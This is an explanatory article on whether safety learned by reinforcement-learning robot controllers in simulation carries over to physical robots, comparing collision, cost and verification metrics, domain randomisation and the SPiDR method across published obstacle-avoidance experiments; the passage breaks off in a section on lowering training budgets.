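# Does safe behaviour learned in simulation survive on a real robot? Evidence from obstacle avoidance and short physical retraining

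## What it means for safe behaviour to carry over from a simulator to a robot

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control software in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers do this because a robot that learns by trial and error needs thousands of attempts, and the early ones go badly. Crashes in simulation don't damage any equipment. But no simulator reproduces a machine and its surroundings exactly, so a robot that avoided every obstacle in simulation may still hit a real one.

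*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal in a simulated arena 10 metres square containing eight cylinders, four in fixed places and four in random ones. The robot sensed the cylinders with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The researchers then moved the learned software to a different machine, a Clearpath Jackal, and ran 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena. The collision rate, the share of trials in which the robot hits something, rose from 1.7% in simulation (five separately trained versions, each tested on ten pairs of start and goal) to 8.0% in the laboratory. The success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. Yet what they call the overall safety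 rate barely changed, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot.

Whether the safe behaviour survived depends on which of these numbers one uses to measure safety. Knowing how the training works helps in choosing between them.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. In He and colleagues' work, the readings are 20 lidar distances, the distance and direction of the goal and a few other numbers, and the action is two commands, one for forward speed and one for turning. The simulator is a program that uses the current situation and the action to calculate where the robot will be a fraction of a second later and what its sensors would read there. After each step the robot receives a reward, a number that is higher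 the better the step served the task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. He and colleagues repeated this over 7,000 runs of at most 300 steps each.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated task with a simple reward for reaching a goal, equal to the distance by which the robot has come closer since the last step, plus a bonus of 1 on arrival. That reward does not account for obstacles. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for every collision, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, was introduced with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate and let the training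 program raise the fine until the car meets it.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind those tasks, made the general argument. Nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can stop the robot learning anything. They proposed keeping the task and the safety requirement apart, as a reward and a cost, and this has become the usual way to write the problem:

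maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its average total reward per run, and C(π) is its average total cost per run. A person chooses the budget d. Many training programs enforce it with an automatic version of the fine. They multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight when the average cost is above d and lower it when the average cost is below d.

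In the simplest case, a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run. The expected cost is then the collision rate, and a limit of d = 0.02 allows an average of two collisions per hundred runs. Often the cost starts earlier. He et al. assign a cost of 1 to every step on which the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.5 metres, and count a collision at 0.4 metres, so that the learning algorithm gets a signal before a collision.

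Suppose, under that second rule, that the goal lies beyond two cylinders and the reward includes a small penalty for time. Driving through the gap takes 50 steps, 8 of them too close to a cylinder, so its cost is 8. Driving round takes 70 steps and has no cost, but earns slightly less. With a budget of 5, always taking the gap exceeds the limit and always going round stays within it. A policy that takes the gap in five runs out of eight is also within the limit, since its expected cost is exactly 5. This mixed policy earns more than always going round, so it is the better solution to the constrained problem. The budget limits only the average cost, so single runs can exceed it without breaking the constraint. To guard against this, He and colleagues limit the average cost of the worst tenth of runs instead.

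A budget can also be loose. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a limit of 25 for navigation runs of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the total, a policy can be inside a hazard on one step in forty and still meet the constraint.

All of this is relative to the dynamics, the rule by which an action in one situation leads to the next. Training can only check the budget against the simulator's dynamics. The central question is therefore whether

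C(π, simulated) ≤ d implies C(π, real) ≤ d

for one and the same policy. Nothing in the mathematics of the constrained problem says that it does, and the example of the gap suggests why it may not. Say the real robot brakes a little late, so that each trip through the gap costs 10 instead of 8. The mixed policy now has an expected cost of 6.25. It is over budget although its choices are the same as before and the simulator was only slightly wrong. Training that pushes the reward up until the budget is spent leaves nothing in reserve for such errors.

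In tests on a remote-controlled race car, As and colleagues found that a policy that met its budget in simulation went far over it in the real world, even though they had trained it across many randomly varied simulations (domain randomisation). They ran five real trials per policy, which is too few to estimate the typical overrun but enough to show that meeting the budget in simulation does not guarantee meeting it in the real world.

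### Four measures that go by the name of safety

Researchers report at least four different quantities as safety, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

The collision rate is the most direct measure, but it depends on what counts as a collision (contact, or coming within some distance) and on whether a collision ends the trial.

Accumulated cost is C(π) in the constrained problem, and what it measures depends on how the task defines cost. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks, includes both a yes-or-no cost for hitting a solid obstacle and a cost that grows as the robot moves further into a hazardous area.

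Time inside a safety margin is the share of a run that the robot spends too close to something. For robots moving among people, researchers often measure how much the robot intrudes into the space a pedestrian is about to occupy.

The fourth measure, which produced the 99% reported by He and colleagues, is a formal check on the network's outputs. After training, they take each state the robot passed through and suppose that its sensor readings were wrong by up to a small fixed amount. Software then computes guaranteed bounds on the commands the network could give. They combine the lowest, middle and highest values of each of the two commands and test the nine resulting pairs in a simple model of the robot's motion. A state counts as safe if none of the nine pairs brings the robot within collision distance before the next command is due. The safety rate is the share of states that pass. The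 guarantee covers only the range of commands, and He and colleagues state that the motion test does not prove that the robot as a whole is safe.

The safety rate can stay steady despite collisions because a robot that crashes spends most of the run far from the thing it hits. In the laboratory runs that ended in a collision, 91.0% of states still passed the check, against 99.9% in successful runs. With eight collisions in a hundred runs, the overall rate is 99.2% if the runs are about equally long. The rate did stay steady, but it would take a great many collisions to change it noticeably.

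In an imagined run, a robot crosses a room in 200 steps and spends 8 of them inside the safety margin. Each step inside the margin adds 1 to the cost. On one of those steps the robot brushes a chair leg, but it continues to the goal. The table also includes a run along the same route at half speed without touching the chair, and one in which the robot never leaves its starting point.

| | Normal speed, one brush | Half speed, no contact | Standing still |
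|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated cost, against a budget of 10 | 8 (within) | 16 (over) | 0 (within) |
| Time inside the margin | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| States that pass the formal check | 198 of 200 | 400 of 400 | all |
| Reaches the goal | yes | yes | no |

Cost adds up over steps and a slower robot takes more steps, so the slower, gentler run goes over budget while the only run with a collision stays within it.

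Published results also rank methods differently depending on the measure. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods in 1,250 simulated runs each, with 20 pedestrians in a space 12 metres square. An older rule-based method called ORCA intruded on people for only 1.10% of the time, the lowest figure, but collided in 27.52% of runs. A learned policy, SafeCrowdNav, intruded for 14.09% of the time and collided in 10.91% of runs. Collisions are so brief that they add almost nothing to the time spent intruding. Average cost can mislead too. Among the methods that He and colleagues compared in simulation, the one with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4.0% of tests, while their own, at 1.52, collided in 1.7%. That difference is too small to rank the two methods on collisions, because results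 varied widely across only five training seeds, but it gives no reason to trust the cost ranking either.

Success rates don't reliably measure safety, because studies differ on whether a run with a collision can count as a success. In the simulated task of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the tip of a robot arm can reach its target by passing through a pillar, and success stays close to 100% even for a policy that collides in four runs out of five. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) examined six published systems that follow written directions through simulated homes. Over 1,839 test runs per system, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. The usual simulator setting hides the consequences of contact by letting a robot slide along whatever it touches. When obstacles were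 made to block the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

Other studies use a measure of success that excludes contact. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) counts a trial as a failure at the first collision, so all 14 successes in 20 real trials of its four-legged robot were free of contact. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports task success and collision-free success as separate rates, and counts a collision-free success only if the robot reached the goal.

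That last rule deals with the robot in the right-hand column of the table, which is perfect on every safety measure but useless. Studies have found similar problems. When Yao and colleagues changed the rule that governed their simulated pedestrians, a robot steered by a classic "social force" rule collided in 6.72% of runs, compared with 10.00% for a robot that planned its path by optimisation. But the social force robot ran out of time in 81.20% of runs and reached its goal in only 12.08%, compared with 89.76% for the planner. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, reports that one policy's collision rate dropped sharply during simulated training, largely because the car had begun to make shorter and more timid trips. In *TASC* (2026), which concerns service robots in crowds, six of eight policies trained for one comparison stand still when no pedestrian is in sight, although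 all eight drive normally when there is at least one.

Stopping is often the right thing to do near people, and *TASC* treats a temporary stop as the safer way to fail. A stopped robot can still record collisions, though, because pedestrians in the *TASC* simulator will walk into it. Readers need a measure of progress alongside the measure of safety. *HiCrowd* (2026) gives both, counting collisions and timeouts separately and also reporting the share of steps on which the robot's speed is zero.

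### Why the robot and the simulator differ

The sim-to-real gap consists of the differences between a simulator and the physical robot and its surroundings that change how a policy performs. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to many sources, and five of them matter most for obstacle avoidance.

- Dynamics: simulators treat bodies as rigid and simplify friction, so a real wheel can slip where a simulated one grips, and a draining battery can leave the motors weaker than the simulator assumed.
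- Sensing: the errors of a real lidar or depth camera vary with distance, surface and light, while many simulators add the same random noise everywhere.
- Delay: real motors respond late and messages to them can arrive late or go missing, while a simulated command usually takes effect at once.
- Appearance: rendered images lack much of the texture, glare and lens distortion of real ones, which matters most to a robot that steers by camera.
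- Behaviour of people and objects: simulated pedestrians follow simple rules that real ones do not, and simulated objects do not bend or deform as real ones can.

The last of these can be large even between two simulations. In tests by Yao and colleagues, changing only the rule the simulated pedestrians followed raised the ORCA robot's success rate from 67.84% to 92.56%. A simulator can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is. Making it look better is more worrying, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes.

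Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the differences between simulation and reality from the resulting performance gap, which they define as the difference in the reward a policy earns in each. The differences between simulation and reality can never be eliminated, but they don't need to be if the policy tolerates them. For safety, the gap in safety cost matters more than the gap in reward, and the two need not change together. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the robot's success rate fell by about a twelfth between simulation and the laboratory, while its collision rate more than quadrupled.

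An engineer can run a simulation-trained policy on the real robot with no further learning, which is called zero-shot transfer, or continue training it on data from that robot, which is called physical retraining or real-world fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues used zero-shot transfer on a wheeled robot among real pedestrians, adding only some clipping and smoothing of its commands. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) used it on a small vehicle in a laboratory corridor, which steered by camera alone and carried out its avoidance manoeuvre in every real trial. Physical retraining exposes the learning algorithm to the robot's true dynamics, but it brings back the danger that simulation avoids, because the robot learns by trial and error on real hardware. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that training would shift towards real robots anyway, because some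 things, above all human behaviour, would prove too hard to simulate.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Some think varied simulation is enough, because a policy that copes with thousands of different simulated worlds will treat the real one as another variation. Others think training must explicitly allow for the simulator's errors by making the policy more cautious where the simulator is least reliable. A third group thinks the policy must also be trained on the physical robot, because every simulator leaves out some of the factors that determine whether the robot hits an obstacle.

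## The view that varied simulation is enough

The first argument for relying on simulation is that crashes there do no damage. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, pointed out that a single collision can wreck a real drone. Real drones also fly for only a short time before someone has to change the battery, which simulated drones don't need. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *NavRL*, trained a policy on 1,024 simulated drones at once, restarting each one after a collision, and finished in about ten hours on one graphics card.

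A simulator can also supply experience that a laboratory cannot, because it can return a drone to exactly the same position as many times as needed. Sadeghi and Levine placed a simulated drone at a random spot, flew it from there in each of 1,681 directions, and measured how close each flight came to an obstacle. The network could therefore learn from all the choices open to the drone, including the bad ones.

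Supporters of zero-shot transfer argue that an inaccurate simulator is good enough if its errors vary widely across the training worlds. If the worlds differ enough, a policy cannot succeed by exploiting the quirks of any one of them. It has to rely on what they share, such as the fact that solid objects block the way. Sadeghi and Levine argued that wider variation makes it more likely that some of the simulated worlds share the properties of the real one.

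### How domain randomisation works

In domain randomisation, which applies this idea, an engineer first lists what the simulator may have wrong and gives each item a range. *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) gives a typical list for a robot that dodges approaching balls. The ball starts between 3 and 5 metres away, the robot starts with a tilt of up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), and a stiffness setting varies between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal value. For a robot that steers by camera, the list would include lighting, colours and textures.

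The training program then draws a value for every item on the list, which gives one simulated world, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The policy runs in all of these worlds, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its average reward across them. With a safety budget, the problem becomes

maximise E[J(π, ξ)] subject to E[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d

where ξ stands for the parameter values that define one world, J and C are the policy's average reward and cost in that world, and E is the average over all the worlds the program might draw. Finally the engineer copies the trained network to the robot and runs it there without further changes.

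A policy that meets a tight collision budget on average must be fairly safe in most of the simulated worlds it trained in. If the budget allows collisions in 2% of runs, for example, the policy can have a collision rate of 20% or more in at most a tenth of those worlds, because a tenth of the worlds at 20% would already use up the whole budget.

But a real robot operates in one world, and a policy's average collision rate across simulated worlds is a poor guide to its rate in any particular one. Imagine a policy that never collides in 95 worlds out of 100 but collides in 40% of its runs in the other five, where the floor is slippery. Its average collision rate is 2%, so it meets the budget. On a real floor like those five, it would collide in two runs out of five.

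A good average across the simulated worlds does not guarantee good performance outside the chosen ranges, and the ranges are guesses. Widening them forces one policy to cope with more extreme conditions, so it may become overly cautious or fail in the rarest cases, which count for little in the average. Some methods therefore use measurements from the real robot to adjust the ranges, an approach that *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes as adaptive domain randomisation. This loses some of the appeal of the original idea, which needed no real data.

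What is varied also matters. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports a walking test, with no obstacles to avoid, in which three policies each had ten trials on uneven ground. The policy trained on varied slopes and the one trained with no randomisation both did well, while the one trained with varied friction alone fell in some of its trials. Ten trials per policy are too few to settle much, but they don't support the idea that any variation is better than none.

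### Two early tests: CAD2RL and robo-gym

Sadeghi and Levine wanted to fly a drone indoors with one ordinary camera, using no real images in training. They modelled twelve hallways, trained in nine, and randomly changed the furniture, lights and wall textures, including wood, stone and carpet. The simulated hallways did not look realistic. The network divides each camera image into a 41 by 41 grid and predicts how safely the drone could fly towards each cell. The drone then heads for the cell predicted to be safest.

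They then flew real drones in two university buildings. In the first, with corridors about 3 metres wide, the drone covered 164 metres in 12 minutes and had six collisions, or one every 27 metres. In the second, which had narrower corridors, glossy walls and stronger air currents, it had four collisions in 55 metres. A comparison network, trained in simulation just to recognise whether the next metre was free, had 13 collisions over 162 metres in the first building and seven over 53 metres in the second. At least one collision every two minutes is far from safe, but much of the policy's avoidance had clearly carried over to real buildings it had never seen.

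To test whether the variety was responsible, Sadeghi and Levine ran a separate experiment on still images. They trained several networks to recognise free space and tested them on 620 real photographs, using a depth camera to establish the right answers. The network trained on random textures and lighting beat two trained on similar hallways with a fixed appearance and one trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the photographs. This is good evidence that variety can matter more than realism for a robot that steers by camera, but the experiment did not measure collisions. Sadeghi and Levine used still images because enough real flights to compare all the networks would have taken too long, and changes in light and air currents would have made the comparison less reliable.

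One of Sadeghi and Levine's crashes shows a limit of the method. A drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The simulated hallways had no reflective doors, and randomizing wood and carpet textures would not have produced one. Sadeghi and Levine expected a modest amount of real data to improve performance substantially, and they did not claim that simulation was enough.

*robo-gym* (Lucchi, Zindler and colleagues, 2020) contains one of the clearest comparisons of the same policy in simulation and on a real robot. The robot, a wheeled MiR100 designed to carry loads in factories and warehouses, had to cross an area of 6 by 8 metres with three obstacles between it and its goal. The policy received 16 laser distances, the robot's speed and the position of the goal. Lucchi and colleagues trained it on 20 simulated copies of the robot, each of which made about 4,500 runs, then tested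 it in 100 simulated and 100 real trials.

| Outcome | Simulation (100 trials) | Real robot (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 93 | 95 |
| Hit an obstacle | 3 | 5 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 0 |

Successes and collisions both went up on the real robot because no trials timed out. 100 real trials are too few to tell whether the rise from three collisions to five means the policy had become less safe. Those trials also covered only about ten obstacle layouts, because Lucchi and colleagues moved the real obstacles once every ten trials.

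This result is strong evidence for zero-shot transfer but weaker evidence for domain randomisation. Lucchi and colleagues varied the positions of the obstacles and the goal, but they describe no variation in friction, sensor noise or delay, and they built the real test area to resemble the simulated one. The policy probably transferred so well because the simulation and the real test differed little. Sixteen laser distances are much the same in a simulator and a laboratory, unlike camera images.

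### Hardware tests of drones, arms and a humanoid

Later researchers studied moving obstacles, robot arms and walking robots. Much of this work reports careful counts from simulation but only demonstrations on hardware.

NavRL, now two years old, is an example. Its drone carries a depth camera, and separate software turns the images into a map of fixed obstacles and boxes around moving ones. The policy receives distances and speeds instead of pixels. Xu and colleagues chose these inputs because they differ little between simulation and reality. The policy was trained in a simulated forest with 350 fixed obstacles and 60 moving ones, and the program added more moving obstacles whenever the success rate passed 80%.

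During flight, a safety filter checks each velocity the policy outputs. If that velocity would lead to a collision within a set time, the filter replaces it with a similar one that should avoid it. Xu and colleagues measured the effect in a second simulator, with 20 runs in each of three very crowded environments. The filter cut average collisions per run from 2.70 to 0.85 with moving obstacles, from 0.95 to 0.65 with fixed obstacles, and from 4.60 to 2.10 with both.

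In the real flights, several people walked towards the drone, which avoided them and reached its destination. Xu and colleagues do not give the number of flights, so these are demonstrations and cannot be used to calculate a collision rate. The filter was also running, so the result reflects both the filter and the learned policy.

That difference can be large on real hardware. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) moved a policy from simulation to a wheeled indoor robot without retraining. With a safety filter on, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 trials and never collided. With the filter off, it reached the goal just as often, but its collision rate was 27.8%, or five trials in 18. The filter had prevented the collisions, so the first result alone could wrongly suggest that the policy had learned to avoid obstacles perfectly.

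Robot arms raise the same problem of separating the policy from the system around it. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a six-jointed factory arm, varying the obstacles and the size of the tool it held. A second network estimates the risk of a future collision. When the estimate is below 0.8, a conventional controller refines the policy's proposed movement for precision. Above 0.8, the policy moves the arm directly. Any result therefore depends on the risk estimate and the conventional controller as well as the policy.

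Lee and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials at each obstacle speed. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it collided in 6% of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 metres per second and in 36% at 0.4 metres per second. The simulation paused while each controller computed its next move, so the trials left out computing delay, one of the usual differences between simulation and reality. They measured positioning accuracy and demonstrated avoidance on the real arm, but did not count collisions there.

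Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, trained four versions of a policy to guide an arm to a target among ten randomly placed spheres. In simulation, with 100 tests per version, the arm reached the target without touching anything in 56% to 78% of tests, depending on the version. On a real arm, with ten tests per version, it did so in 40% to 70%.

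The real task had only two obstacles, so it seemed easier. The version that came second in simulation, at 75%, did worst on the real arm, with four clean runs out of ten. The version that came last in simulation, at 56%, tied for first with seven. Ten trials are too few to rank the four versions, but the simulated scores clearly did not reliably predict performance on the real arm. Ikeshima and colleagues blame some of the collisions on the camera, which could not see behind the obstacles. The simulator had calculated all distances directly from the objects' shapes, so the policy had trained with complete information, and randomising the obstacle positions could not prepare it for missing data.

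*CBF-RL*, by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, takes the opposite approach to NavRL: it uses a safety filter during training and removes it afterwards. The filter rests on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For obstacle avoidance, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The filter allows a movement only if

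rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. With α set to 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one half a metre away at up to half a metre per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the point of contact. In training, the filter corrects any movement that breaks the rule, and the policy loses reward for having proposed it.

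The loss of reward is essential for a policy to work reliably without the filter. Yang and colleagues tested their policies in 1,000 random simulated arenas, with the robot modelled as a disc moving on a flat surface. A policy trained with the filter but without the loss of reward learned to depend on the filter's corrections. It succeeded in 98.8% of arenas with the filter on, but in only 38.7% with it off. A policy trained with both succeeded in 92.7% of arenas without the filter.

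They then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in 4,096 randomised simulations and ran it on the real machine with no filter to correct its movements. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it straight into them. The avoidance therefore came from the policy itself, which makes this better evidence for learned safety than NavRL's flights. But Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials or failures, so this demonstration does not show how reliable the avoidance is.

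Unfamiliar objects are still a common cause of the failures that researchers report. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes ten real trials, indoors and outdoors, of a wheeled robot that steered by camera. The robot succeeded in 60% of the indoor trials and 40% of the outdoor ones. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle that had not appeared in training, such as a small kerb, which is the same problem as with the glass door ten years earlier.

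### Does training in more worlds help?

If variety makes a policy transfer, training in more simulated worlds should give better results on hardware. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) tested this, although on walking and not on obstacle avoidance. It compared two policies for making a four-legged Unitree Go1 follow speed and turning commands, one trained in 128 randomised simulations and the other in 8,192. The two performed about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policy from 128 simulations was less stable and earned a much lower reward, while the one from 8,192 walked well with no further learning.

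An example with invented numbers shows how two policies can score alike in simulation and perform so differently outside it. Suppose each simulation keeps one set of parameter values throughout, and one combination in a hundred makes the robot hard to balance. Among 128 simulations, about one will be difficult in this way, and there is a 28% chance that none will. Among 8,192, about 82 will. A policy that falls over in all the difficult simulations still loses only about 1% of its average score, so the average hardly reveals whether it has learned to cope with them. If the real robot resembles one of those simulations, a policy that hasn't learned to cope will fall over.

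The experiment supports the view that varied simulation can be enough. The policy trained in the larger set of worlds needed no practice on the robot, which suggests that some failures of zero-shot transfer come from too little variety rather than a lack of real data. The evidence would be stronger if only variety had changed, but the number of parallel simulations also affects how much new data the learning algorithm receives between updates, which may account for part of the difference.

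In the same experiment, the simulation score did not show that 128 worlds were too few, so an engineer who stopped there would have found out only when the real robot began to wobble. That may be acceptable for a walking robot in a laboratory, but for a robot that has to avoid people, the first sign of too little variety could be a collision.

The success of 8,192 simulations in this task also does not establish that the same number would be enough for obstacle avoidance. Simulators reproduce walking on flat ground comparatively well, and the experiment measured reward and stability, not collisions. More samples cover the chosen ranges more densely but do not extend them, so they cannot add a reflective door that nobody thought to include. Even within those ranges, a robot can do well on average and still be unsafe in one of the simulated worlds, and varied training did not keep the race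 car in *SPiDR* within its budget.

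## The view that training must allow for the simulator's errors

Some researchers conclude from cases like the race car's that more variety in simulation will not be enough. They keep domain randomisation, but they also want the policy to leave a safety margin and to be most careful in situations that a simulator predicts badly. Earlier methods for transferring a safe policy assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety would stay the same in the new environment. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this assumption often fails in practice.

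### Why a budget met on average can fail on hardware

Suppose an engineer trains a policy on three simulated cars that differ only in how well their tyres grip. The budget allows an average cost of 1 per run. The first two cars never do anything unsafe, so their cost is 0, while the third slides in corners and has a cost of 3. The average is 1, so the policy meets the budget. If the real car slides like the third, its cost will be three times what the engineer allowed.

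Training tends to produce this kind of result, because a low cost on the two cars with good grip allows the policy a higher cost on the third. Adding more cars in the same proportions does not change this. A limit on the worst runs would help, since nearly all of them would come from the sliding car. He et al. set such a limit, but their worst runs came from a simulator, so the limit could not guard against an error that every simulated run shared.

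As and colleagues also constructed a case in which averaging plays no part. A robot has two possible first moves. Each leads at random either to a place where the robot earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, or to a place where it does neither. With one choice of numbers, the first move leads to the costly place 55% of the time in every simulation, and the second 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 60% and 55%. The budget corresponds to a 55% chance of reaching the costly place.

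Training picks the first move, which earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation. On the real robot, that move exceeds the budget, while the second would have been safe. Running more simulations cannot reveal the error, because they all contain it. The error here is five percentage points, but any such error, however small, has the same effect when training uses the whole budget.

Wider randomisation does not reliably help either. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues trained policies with four ranges for the car's throttle setting, from 0.4–0.6 up to 0.1–0.9. When they tested the policies in a more detailed simulator, the car went over budget even with the wider ranges. The detailed simulator included the forces between tyre and ground, which the training simulator left out, and varying the throttle setting cannot reproduce a tyre losing its grip.

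### How SPiDR charges the policy for uncertainty

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a charge to the cost wherever the simulator's predictions look unreliable. As and colleagues start from an upper limit on the real cost:

C(π, real) ≤ E[C(π, ξ)] + E[γL / (1 − γ) × D(s, a)]

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which ordinary domain randomisation already keeps within the budget. The second is an allowance for the simulator's errors. D(s, a) is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the real next state when the robot takes action a in state s. L is the most the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The discount factor γ, which is just below 1, gives later costs less weight.

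The second term comes from replacing the simulator with the real world for a single step. The robot then ends up a distance D from where the simulator would have put it, so its future cost changes by at most L × D. Such an error can occur at every step, and adding up the discounted errors gives the factor γ / (1 − γ).

The allowance can be large even for a good simulator. Suppose γ = 0.99, the average error is 2 centimetres per step, and the expected future cost rises by at most 5 for each metre the robot is out of place. The second term is then 0.99 × 5 / 0.01 × 0.02, or 9.9, which leaves only 0.1 of a budget of 10 for cost in simulation. The real cost may be far lower than this limit, because many errors cancel out or happen where there is nothing to hit.

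Both terms are averages over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. The training program can therefore add the allowance to the cost at each step, and the policy can lower its total by avoiding steps where the allowance is high. If the combined cost stays within the budget, so does the real cost.

Unfortunately nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement between simulations. At each step, the program takes the current state and action and runs them through several simulators with different parameter values. It calculates the variance of each component of the predicted next states, such as position and speed, and adds the variances together to get v(s, a). The cost that the policy pays becomes

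c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

where λ is a number that the engineer chooses. The rest of the training is ordinary domain randomisation with the same budget d.

If the three simulated cars are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres from the kerb in a gentle turn, the variance is about 0.00007 and the penalty, with λ = 30, is 0.002. If they are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres from it in a fast turn, the variance is about 0.027 and the penalty is 0.8. The penalty applies to all three cars, including those that take the fast turn cleanly. Their good grip can therefore no longer offset the third car's slides, and the policy loses the least reward by slowing down before the corner.

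In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, v was highest when the pole was close to upright and the cart was pushing it. At that point, a small difference in the simulator decides which way the pole falls, so the penalty was highest where one would expect the simulator to be least reliable. The extra calculation adds little training time. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators per step were enough to keep the policy within budget.

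An alternative is to train against the worst simulation in the set, which would also catch the sliding car. According to As and colleagues, such methods usually require engineers to rebuild their training software, because the program has to search for the worst case while the policy is still learning. SPiDR avoids this by changing only the cost.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The real race car had to reach a goal without entering any of three circular areas that stood for obstacles. The penalty for entering one equalled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a crash at speed drew a far larger penalty than a gentle touch. Each step outside the arena added a penalty of 1. As and colleagues trained five policies with each method, using a different random seed for each, and ran each policy five times on the real car.

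The policies trained with SPiDR met the budget both in simulation and on the real car, while those trained with plain domain randomisation met it only in simulation. The SPiDR policies also did better at the task, because the others drove so fast that they often overshot the goal.

This test of obstacle avoidance was narrow. The goal and the obstacles never moved, and every run began in roughly the same place. A motion-capture system tracked the car, so the car did not have to detect anything with its own sensors. The experiment therefore isolates errors in the simulated dynamics. It gives good evidence that SPiDR can compensate for such errors on one course, but no evidence about a robot that misjudges distances or meets an unfamiliar object. The only camera-based policy that As and colleagues trained with SPiDR was for a simulated pole-balancing task.

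The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow speed and turning commands on flat ground with no obstacles. Each step on which any joint came too close to the end of its range counted 1 against the budget, because extreme leg positions can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall. Each policy had ten real trials with the same sequence of commands. Plain domain randomisation again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot. As and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to hardware, so SPiDR's extra caution did not noticeably harm the walking.

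As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an existing method that prepares for unfavourable outcomes without randomised simulations. The Go1 followed the commands in only about 12% of trials with RAMU and fell in the rest, but it never fell with SPiDR. This is weak evidence about the value of SPiDR's penalty, because the RAMU policies were trained in a single simulated world. They expect RAMU to transfer better when combined with domain randomisation.

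Tests between simulators also support this view, and they let researchers measure the gap exactly. As and colleagues trained policies for six tasks and tested them in simulators that changed properties training had not varied, such as mass or length. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation exceeded it on every one. On each task, the total penalty roughly matched or exceeded the difference between training and testing costs, although with almost no margin for a walking humanoid.

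Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, independently tested SPiDR on three simulated tasks, including a navigation task with 16 hazardous areas, using 20 training seeds per task. For each task, they deliberately trained in a simulator that made the task look safer than it was. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all three, but earned less reward than their own method. They also had to tune its penalty separately for each test environment.

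### Why not just lower the budget?

A simpler way to leave a reserve is to train with a smaller budget than the robot is allowed. As and colleagues tested this on the real race car, with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The lower budgets reduced the real cost, but not by enough.

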